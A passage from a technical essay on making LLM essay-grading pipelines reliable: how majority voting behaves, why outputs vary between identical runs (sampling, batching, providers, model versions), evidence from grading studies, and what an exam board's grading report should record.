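| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
| | 15 | 255 | 94% | 96% |
| | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

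With voting, GPT-5.2's success rate jumps between 0% and 100% as the puzzle grows, whereas it would fall steadily if success depended on length. The apparent reason for the jumps is that some sizes contain a move that the model reliably gets wrong and others don't. When *p* = 0.4 on a single move, the formula gives a 23% chance of getting it right with a lead of three and under 2% with a lead of ten.

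LEAD samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they don't, it asks the model to write out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the position before it. It discards any sequence from the earlier position that contradicts the move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the disputed move, and sampling continues until one answer leads by three votes.

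Starting earlier can help because a move may be hard only when it comes first. On one board, GPT-5.2 got one move right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

LEAD uses many tokens, about 7.0 million per solution for o4-mini with 13 checkers, compared with 1.5 million for voting. LEAD also fails if all the initial samples agree on a wrong move. For the largest boards with GPT-5.2 and Qwen, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial samples to 70 to make this less likely.

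Most of o4-mini's errors came from writing the new position, not from choosing the move. It would lose a checker when copying a long row of identical letters. A simpler repair for a working pipeline would be to have the model choose the move and have code update the board. Pushkin and Abbé ruled out tools because they wanted to study the models unaided.

### Voting on less artificial tasks

In general, as the number of samples grows, a vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *When More Sampling Hurts*). More samples make a correct answer more likely to appear, but the vote may still select a wrong one.

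Voting often missed correct plans in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, a study of disaster planning by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Chen behind SHERPA). Models had to combine specialised tools, such as flood mapping, into a plan. With 32 independent samples per task, GPT-4o mini produced a correct plan at least once on 139 of 183 tasks, but the vote chose a correct plan on only 121. Across all models and sampling methods, the vote passed over a correct plan on 10% to 19% of tasks. In 57 of 60 cases the researchers examined, the winning plan contained a real mistake, such as the wrong tool or the wrong input. Accuracy stopped improving after about four to eight samples.

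Models make fewer errors when they reason, but their wrong answers are more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. On a maths benchmark, two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning also cut the number of problems that the models usually got wrong by a factor of 2.7. Voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on that benchmark, with or without reasoning.

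Some judgements hardly vary between runs. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted how individual people would vote, and over 99% of its predictions were the same in all five runs. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that voting over three identical calls on legal documents changed accuracy by less than half a point in either direction.

Voting between different models can do better if they fail on different inputs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) reports that a vote masked 36 of 37 single-model failures in a small test on chemical hazard codes. The failures clustered on a few of the seven substances, and the two models had a 4-in-7 chance of not failing on any of the same ones. Different models often share errors, though. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

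### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, claim that a voting system for businesses makes 3.4 errors per million steps, 14,700 times fewer than single calls to GPT-4o mini. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million. The system splits work into small steps and runs each one five times across several models. It groups answers with similar meanings and accepts the largest group if it has at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise it adds samples, up to 13.

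The figure comes from a formula that assumes errors are independent, and the paper does not report how many steps the team tested. Showing such a low rate by testing would take nearly 900,000 steps without an error. For 13 votes and a 5% error rate per sample, the formula gives about 1.0 per million, not 3.4, so 3.4 seems to be the target copied into the results.

The acceptance rule also undermines the claim. A 3–2 vote is exactly 60%, so the system accepts it without taking more samples. If the wrong answers agree, as the formula assumes, at least three of the five votes are wrong about 1,160 times in a million. In one of the paper's examples, a 3–2 vote triggers more samples, contrary to the stated rule. Even if every 3–2 vote did so, wrong majorities of at least 4–1 would occur about 30 times in a million.

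The independence assumption matters most. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. Their own bound for correlated errors is

error ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error if independent) + ρ × *p*,

and with ρ = 0.08 and *p* = 0.05 it allows about 4,000 errors per million. That would still be a twelvefold improvement on a single call, but it is more than a thousand times the claimed rate. They say the system could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99. For their bound to guarantee 3.4 per million with 13 votes, the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005.

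They accept that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share, and expect such errors when a task is ambiguous or the models lack specialist knowledge. Both conditions seem likely in some of their examples, such as judging the urgency of customer complaints and interpreting contracts.

### Voting on the essay

Voting works poorly at the EXTRACT step because two good lists of a student's points will rarely match word for word. It works better at MATCH if each call decides one criterion and answers "met" or "not met". Code then counts identical verdicts and adds up the marks, which is different from averaging repeated grades.

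If the mark scheme has ten criteria and MATCH gets each one right 95% of the time, it judges all ten correctly for about 60% of essays with single calls. Voting to a lead of three raises this to 99.9% and takes about 33 calls per essay.

Now suppose that MATCH misunderstands one criterion and gets it right only 30% of the time. Single calls get all ten criteria right for 19% of essays, and voting lowers this to 7%. Voting nearly eliminates errors on the other nine criteria, but it makes an error on the tenth almost certain.

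In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), models judged worked maths solutions that the researchers had altered. Majority voting lowered one open model's accuracy on one of the questions from 76.3% to 32.0%, because the model kept applying the same wrong rule. Voting was more useful after the researchers had trained a model for the task.

Essay marking probably has many errors that voting cannot correct. The models that gave learners' essays far fewer top marks than human raters did would presumably do the same on every vote. If MATCH sees only the list from EXTRACT, voting on MATCH cannot restore a point that EXTRACT left out.

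Before adding votes, the developer should run each criterion many times on essays with known marks and check the results for each one separately, because an average can hide a bad criterion. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one point to another even in a chain of near-identical arithmetic steps. If MATCH usually gets a criterion right, the developer can put it to a vote and send close results to a person. A criterion that MATCH usually gets wrong needs clearer wording, sample answers or a human marker.

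## Why automatic grades change between identical runs

Averaging and voting are useful because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A student's mark can therefore depend on when the pipeline ran. Even if the essay and the prompts stay the same, the mark can change because the model picks tokens at random, the server rounds its sums differently, or the request goes to another provider or a newer version of the model. *Reproducibility* means getting the same result when the same input is run again, but a reproducible result can still be wrong.

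### Random choice of tokens

Suppose that when SCORE marks an essay, the model gives 13 marks a probability of 0.15, 14 marks 0.50 and 15 marks 0.35. At a temperature of 1, it picks among them with those probabilities, so two runs give the same mark 0.15² + 0.50² + 0.35² = 39.5% of the time.

Any other temperature *T* changes each probability *pᵢ* to

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*).

At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.06, 0.63 and 0.31, and two runs agree half the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of 14 approaches 1.

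That steady 14 hides the model's uncertainty, since the other two marks together had half the probability. An exam board that wants to know how doubtful a mark is would learn more from several runs at a higher temperature.

Temperature zero is also not always available. The newest Claude models take no temperature setting, and Spörer (2026) reports in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* that the open model Kimi K2.6 rejects requests at temperature zero.

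### Rounding and the server's batch

Companies' servers often return different outputs for the same input at temperature zero, though in theory the output should always be the same. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this back to 1,000. Adding another 4 has the same result, so the total is 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

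A server processes many customers' requests together in a *batch* because its chips work more efficiently that way. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, which changes the order in which it adds the numbers. An essay might share a batch with three other requests at noon and thirty in the evening. The Thinking Machines article, in a passage Willison quotes, gives this changing load as the main reason that the results of nearly all such services vary. Changing load affects services on ordinary processors as well as those on graphics chips.

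The rounding differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 280 tokens into a reply. One token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest possible change for a score of that size in the number format used. This reversed the order of the two leading candidates, and the rest of the reply diverged.

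In this example the outputs varied even though the request was running alone, so batching is not the only cause. Part of Nvidia's standard software gave varying results, and the outputs became identical when the researchers turned it off.

A longer reply has more places where two tokens are almost equally likely, so a grader that explains its reasoning has more chances to diverge between runs than one that writes only a number. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the batch size, the number of chips or the chip version could change a model's answers, most of all in reasoning models, where a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. But reasoning can also make the grade more accurate, so removing it just to get more consistent grades could be a mistake.

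Two replies can also differ in wording and still lead to the same action. When Qi, Reviriego and colleagues changed the batch for 188 requests that asked a model to call a function, only two of the calls changed.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines released versions of the basic operations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS used this work to add a repeatable mode to SGLang, an open-source program for running models. In one Thinking Machines test, as summarised in an OpenAI developer forum thread also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the repeatable version gave the same reply every time but took 42 seconds instead of 26. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues measured a larger slowdown with vLLM, another such program, where replies took 2.2 to 2.5 times as long. The slowdown affects every request on the server, including those that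 don't need to be repeatable.

BlockLock, their own method, keeps the standard operations and fixes the shape of the batch instead. Suppose the server always processes four requests at a time, in rows of 192 tokens. The program pads a 150-token essay prompt with 42 tokens and puts it in the same row every time. The other three rows can hold anything, padded to the same length. Each row has its own sums, and their order depends on the shape of the batch, which never changes.

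The tests covered five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and ran each prompt ten times with different requests alongside it. Two runs of the same prompt produced identical text 52.59% of the time with ordinary batching and every time with BlockLock. On average, BlockLock added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time on vLLM and 0.5% to 0.8% on PyTorch, the standard library for such models. The padding can add more, and it increased the running time by 43.5% on one group of four requests.

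The guarantee holds only while the hardware, software, batch size and row length stay the same. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues have not tested the method on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token and include many of the largest open models. Only the server's operator can use the method, so an exam board that rents a commercial model depends on the provider. Repeatable arithmetic also does not make the grades more accurate. If the model gives 14 and 15 marks nearly equal probability, the essay will get the same mark every time, even if the other is better.

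### Other providers and other versions

Several companies may offer the same open model, each running it on its own chips and software. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark physics essays three times through each of two providers. The essays were ranked very similarly through both, with a correlation of 0.93, but the average marks differed by about 2 out of 100. Because this shift affects all the essays marked through a provider, changing provider halfway through an exam season would favour one group of students.

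Whether a model answers at all can depend on the service used to reach it. Spörer tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of the questions through its developer's own service but answered all 20 when the same requests went through an intermediary. Most of the refusals involved reports by Chinese state-owned companies, one of which quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, but the six about Nintendo had no apparent reason. A pipeline that marks essays on modern Chinese history could run into the same filter.

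Model names can also hide a change of version. Spörer ran DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 under the same undated name, "deepseek-chat", and cannot confirm which version answered in either run. The answers differed on 1,527 of the 2,967 questions. Some of those differences must come from random sampling, since Spörer left the temperature at the provider's default, but nobody can now work out how many. The model listed as Gemini 3 Pro in Spörer's results ran under the identifier "gemini-3.1-pro-preview".

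The judge also changed version during the study. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers of 16 models, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the other four with the same prompt. Spörer had other judges regrade 100 answers, and they agreed on 89% to 94%. Cohen's kappa, which counts only agreement beyond chance, was between 0.78 and 0.88. This is good agreement, and precise instructions probably helped. For example, an answer about key figures had to include at least 60% of the expected figures and all the headline ones.

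Spörer concludes that the grades do not depend on the judge's version. That seems right overall but less certain for close rankings. Kimi K2.6, graded by Opus 4.8, scored 83.5%, and GLM 5, graded by Opus 4.6, scored 82.0%. If one judge usually gave the higher grade when the two disagreed, using the same judge for both models could reverse their order. The check also compared different judges, so it does not show how often one judge would repeat its own grades.

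### Short answers and essays

Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark the same work repeatedly at temperature zero. It marked 1,151 short physics questions five times and 60 essay scripts six times. Each script had five essays of about 300 words, marked out of 20, and the model returned only a number.

| | Short questions | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark in every run | 89% to 93% of answers | About 10% of single essays, and none of the 60 script totals |
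| Typical change | One mark | A spread of 3.0 to 3.4 marks out of 100 in a script's total |
| Largest change | More than two marks on a few multi-step questions | 15 marks out of 100 |

The *spread* here is the standard deviation of a script's total across runs. The low figure is for runs where the model had marking guidance, and the high one is for runs without it.

Most of the short questions were worth one or two marks, and the model gave nearly all the probability to a single score. When Yeadon and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.4 or 0.8, 91% to 97% of the marks were still the same in all five runs, so random sampling added very little variation. An essay marked out of 20 has several defensible marks, and the model probably assigns almost equal probability to some of them. A tiny rounding difference can then change which one is ranked highest.

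A spread of 3.4 means that two runs on the same script differ by about 3.8 marks on average. Two of the human markers differed by 6.84 marks on average, so the model's grades varied less between runs than the human grades did between markers.

### Homework notebooks

*Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) presents an automatic grader for notebooks, documents in which students combine code, charts and written analysis. Four OpenAI models each graded the same homework by 23 students five times.

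| Model | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest change in a student's total | Cost of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15 of 23 | 1.0 point | $12.07 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11 of 23 | 3.0 points | $2.57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 of 23 | 6.5 points | $3.05 |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 23 | 5.0 points | $18.12 |

The newer and more capable models graded least consistently. Hajizada and colleagues attribute this largely to temperature, since the GPT-4.1 models ran at 0 and the GPT-5 models do not accept anything below 1. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways. For example, the GPT-5 models reason at length before they answer. The study did not test GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 1, which would have separated the effect of temperature from the other differences.

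They advise against marking with models that don't support a low temperature unless there are extra stability checks and human review. Choosing a model mainly for its stability seems too strict, because a less steady model could still be closer to the right mark on average. Averaging several runs can reduce the variation, but five runs of GPT-5 cost over seven times as much as one run of GPT-4.1.

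Each question's grade also came with a label of low, medium or high confidence, so that staff could look at the doubtful ones first. GPT-4.1 always repeated its labels, while GPT-5 mini changed 9.7% of them between runs. With GPT-5 mini, which answers a person checks would therefore be partly random.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Some judges pick the better of two answers instead of giving a mark. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. The *flip rate* is the share of trials whose verdict differs from the most common one. If 43 of 50 trials favour the same answer, the flip rate is 14%.

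| Judge | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Yagubyan describes about one in seven verdicts as changing on a rerun at temperature 1. Two single runs disagree more often than that, probably closer to one time in five, because either run can give the unusual verdict.

The flips were concentrated in certain questions. Fourteen of the 29 had an average flip rate of 2.9%, and the other 15 averaged 23.6%. The less stable questions were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini gave mixed verdicts on seven questions and split evenly on one.

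Yagubyan suggests that rounding and batching explain the flips that remain at temperature zero, but changes in answer order are at least as likely an explanation. The program randomly changed which answer came first, so the inputs were not identical. A judge that favours the first answer would flip whenever the order changed, even on a server with repeatable arithmetic. The rates at temperature zero also rest on only ten trials per question. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so the judges would probably be steadier on pairs with a clear winner.

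The same judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. A single score typically varied by 0.6 points between runs, giving it a margin of error of about ±1.2. The average difference between the two answers was 0.19 to 0.36 points, so a score of 8 for one answer and 9 for the other is weak evidence that the second is better.

On average, the majority verdict from three trials matched the majority from all 50 trials about 90% of the time, and matching it 95% of the time took 11 trials. For the 15 unsteady questions, reaching even 90% agreement took 15 trials. These figures show how many trials it takes to find a judge's usual verdict, but Yagubyan did not check those verdicts against people's.

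### Steady marks that are wrong

The short physics questions give the clearest evidence that steady marks can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues also gave the models false solutions, for example with the sign of the answer reversed or its value doubled. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 89.5% of the answers the same mark in all five runs when it had a false solution, and 89.4% when it had none. But its average error doubled, from 18.5% of the available marks with no solution to 36.9% with a false one. With the correct solution, the error was 11.2%. A test of reproducibility will therefore not find a mistake in the mark scheme.

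DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the essays similarly each time, with an average correlation of about 0.85 between runs. Its correlation with the human ranking was only about 0.1, so run-to-run variation explains little of its disagreement with the human markers.

The human markers agreed too little for their marks to show whether the model ranks essays badly. The average correlation between any two of the five markers was just 0.054. By a standard formula for the reliability of averages, even a perfect judge of whatever quality the five agreed on would reach a correlation of only about 0.4 with their average mark. The model may be ranking the essays by something real that the markers didn't consistently reward, or by something irrelevant, such as style, but we can't tell which from this test.

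Average error can also fall because the models' marks move closer to the human average, even if the models rank the essays no better. The five models in the main study gave the essays 52.4 marks on average, compared with 66.3 from the human markers. Adding marking guidance to the prompt hardly helped, but adding five sample scripts with their human marks raised the models' average to 64.0. The average error of their combined marks fell from 13.4 to 3.2, less than the typical difference between two human markers, but the correlation with the human ranking stayed close to zero.

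The models seem to have picked up the usual range of marks from the sample scripts. The average human marks for the middle 90% of scripts ranged only from about 61 to 71, so a program that gave every script 66 would usually be within five marks. An exam board should therefore first check whether its human markers agree on a ranking, then check an automatic marker's ranking as well as its average error.

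Hajizada and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark 20 old submissions for one lab test. It ranked the students in nearly the same order as the teaching staff did, with a correlation of 0.93 between their totals, but its totals differed from the staff's by an average of 26.3 points out of 130.

### The grading scale and the judge's instructions

A developer can ask for a mark out of 5, 10 or 100, and the choice can change the result. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on each of the three scales, with fractions allowed. The items came from six benchmarks on subjects such as toxic language, summaries and chatbot replies. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means the scores match exactly.

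| Scale | Agreement between models and people | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li, Zhao and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale, but its advantage is small and depends on the task. Agreement with people was best on the 0–10 scale for chatbot replies and on the 0–100 scale for judging whether two sentences mean the same. The temperature could matter as much as the scale. When they raised it from 0.1 to 0.4, Llama's agreement with people on the 0–10 scale fell from 0.753 to 0.694, a bigger change than the average gap between the best and worst scales.

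They also converted each model's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. The scores for toxic language matched well, with an average agreement of 0.949. For chatbot replies the average was 0.740, and for the weakest model, Mistral 7B, it was 0.479. A mark of 7 out of 10 therefore doesn't always correspond to 70 out of 100 from the same model. But all these runs used a temperature of 1, and they didn't run the same scale twice, so some of the mismatch is probably variation between runs.

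A judge's prompt can matter as much as the prompt of any other stage. Yagubyan gave two judges a second version of their instructions on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. The new version also asked the judge to work step by step, so the wording was not the only change. With only 20 trials per version, the majority could also change by chance on questions where the verdicts split almost evenly.

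For the essay pipeline, keeping to one scale matters more than which scale the exam board picks. If MATCH decides each criterion separately and code adds up the marks, no model has to place an essay on a scale. If SCORE gives an overall mark, the board should specify in the instructions what earns each level, and test any change of scale or wording on essays with known marks.

### A script two marks above the pass line

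Suppose a script's mark varies from run to run with a spread of 3.4, as in the physics essays, and its average over many runs is 2 marks above the pass line. If the variation follows a normal distribution and the runs are independent, the average of *n* runs falls below the line with probability

P(fail) = Φ(−*m* × √*n* / σ),

where *m* is the distance from the line, σ is the spread of a single run, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. For one run, this is Φ(−2/3.4) = Φ(−0.59), or about 28%. Averaging four runs halves the spread to 1.7, and the script then fails about 12% of the time.

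| Script's long-run average | One run | Average of 4 runs | Average of 9 runs | Average of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mark above the line | 38% | 28% | 19% | 12% |
| 2 marks above | 28% | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| 5 marks above | 7% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Averaging is therefore worthwhile for scripts a few marks from the line, but not for those very close to it. A script 1 mark above the line needs 16 runs to be as safe as a script 2 marks above it with four runs. It makes more sense to have a person grade scripts that close than to keep running the model. With four runs per script, the board could send a person every script whose average is within 3.4 marks of the line, which is twice the spread of that average.

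The normal distribution seems a reasonable assumption. With 60 scripts, six runs each and a spread of 3.4, one or two scripts should vary by 15 marks or more, which fits the largest change that Yeadon and colleagues reported. It is less certain that the runs are independent. Runs at temperature zero within a few minutes of one another may be processed in similar batches and repeat the same result, in which case the board would learn less from four runs than the table suggests. The developer can check whether the average of four runs varies half as much as a single run.

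The runs also have to cover the whole pipeline. If the developer repeats only SCORE, every run uses the same list from EXTRACT and the same matches, so the marks vary less than they would if the whole pipeline ran again. Full runs could also differ because CHECK might send an essay back to MATCH in one run and not in another.

An exam board needs to fix the number of runs in advance, because otherwise each appeal gives the student another chance to pass by luck. A script whose average is 2 marks below the pass mark passes a single run 28% of the time. If the student can ask for one rerun and keep the better result, the chance of passing rises to 48%, and with two reruns it rises to 62%.

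Averaging does nothing about *bias*, an error that goes the same way in every run. If the bias is *b*, the average squared error after *n* runs is

*b*² + σ²/*n*,

and more runs shrink only the second part. Suppose the marker is 14 marks too harsh, roughly the gap between the five models and the human markers on the physics essays. Taking the square root, the typical error is 14.4 marks with one run and 14.1 with four. A script that deserves to pass by 2 marks would average 12 below the line. It might pass on a lucky single run about twice in 10,000 tries, and averaging would remove even that chance.

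To correct a bias, the board needs a sample of scripts with reliable human marks. If the model's marks are too low by about the same amount on every script, the board can add the average difference to each mark. If they are too low on some kinds of essay and too high on others, a single adjustment makes some marks worse.

Disagreement between different models can help find errors, but mainly where each question has one right answer. Yeadon and colleagues found that the 20% of short questions on which the five models disagreed most contained 59% of the total error in the models' average marks. On the essays, choosing the scripts with the most disagreement for a person to mark would have caught less of the error than choosing at random. Variation in an essay's marks can therefore be a sign that a pass or fail decision is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the mark is wrong.

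### What a grading report should record

If a student disputes a mark, someone has to be able to work out how the pipeline produced it. For that, the exam board should keep:

- **The input.** This means the essay exactly as the model received it, the full prompt for every stage, the mark scheme and any sample essays. Hajizada and colleagues store a *hash* of the mark scheme with every grade, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits it. A hash shows that the text has changed but not what it was, so the board needs the text too.
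- **The model and the route.** The record should have the exact dated identifier, the provider, any intermediary, and the time of each call. A name like "deepseek-chat" is not enough.
- **The settings.** These include the temperature, the reasoning mode, the limit on output length, the grading scale and the rounding rule. If the provider doesn't allow a temperature setting, the record should say so.
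- **The machine**, if the board runs the model itself. Repeating a run exactly requires the same type and number of chips, software versions, number format and batch size.
- **Every run.** The board should save the output of every stage and the essay's route through the states, including refusals, failed calls and retries. If it keeps only the runs that finished, the marks will look steadier than they were.
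- **The decision rule.** This covers how many runs each essay gets, how the program combines them, and which results go to a person. The board should write it down before marking starts.
- **The test results.** These should give the spread of marks between runs and the agreement with human markers in both marks and ranking, along with how well the human markers agree with one another.

The saved outputs matter most in the long run. Providers retire their models, so an appeals board may be unable to repeat a run a year later, even with perfect records. But a person can still use the list from EXTRACT, the verdicts from MATCH and the quotations behind them to check whether the student earned the mark.
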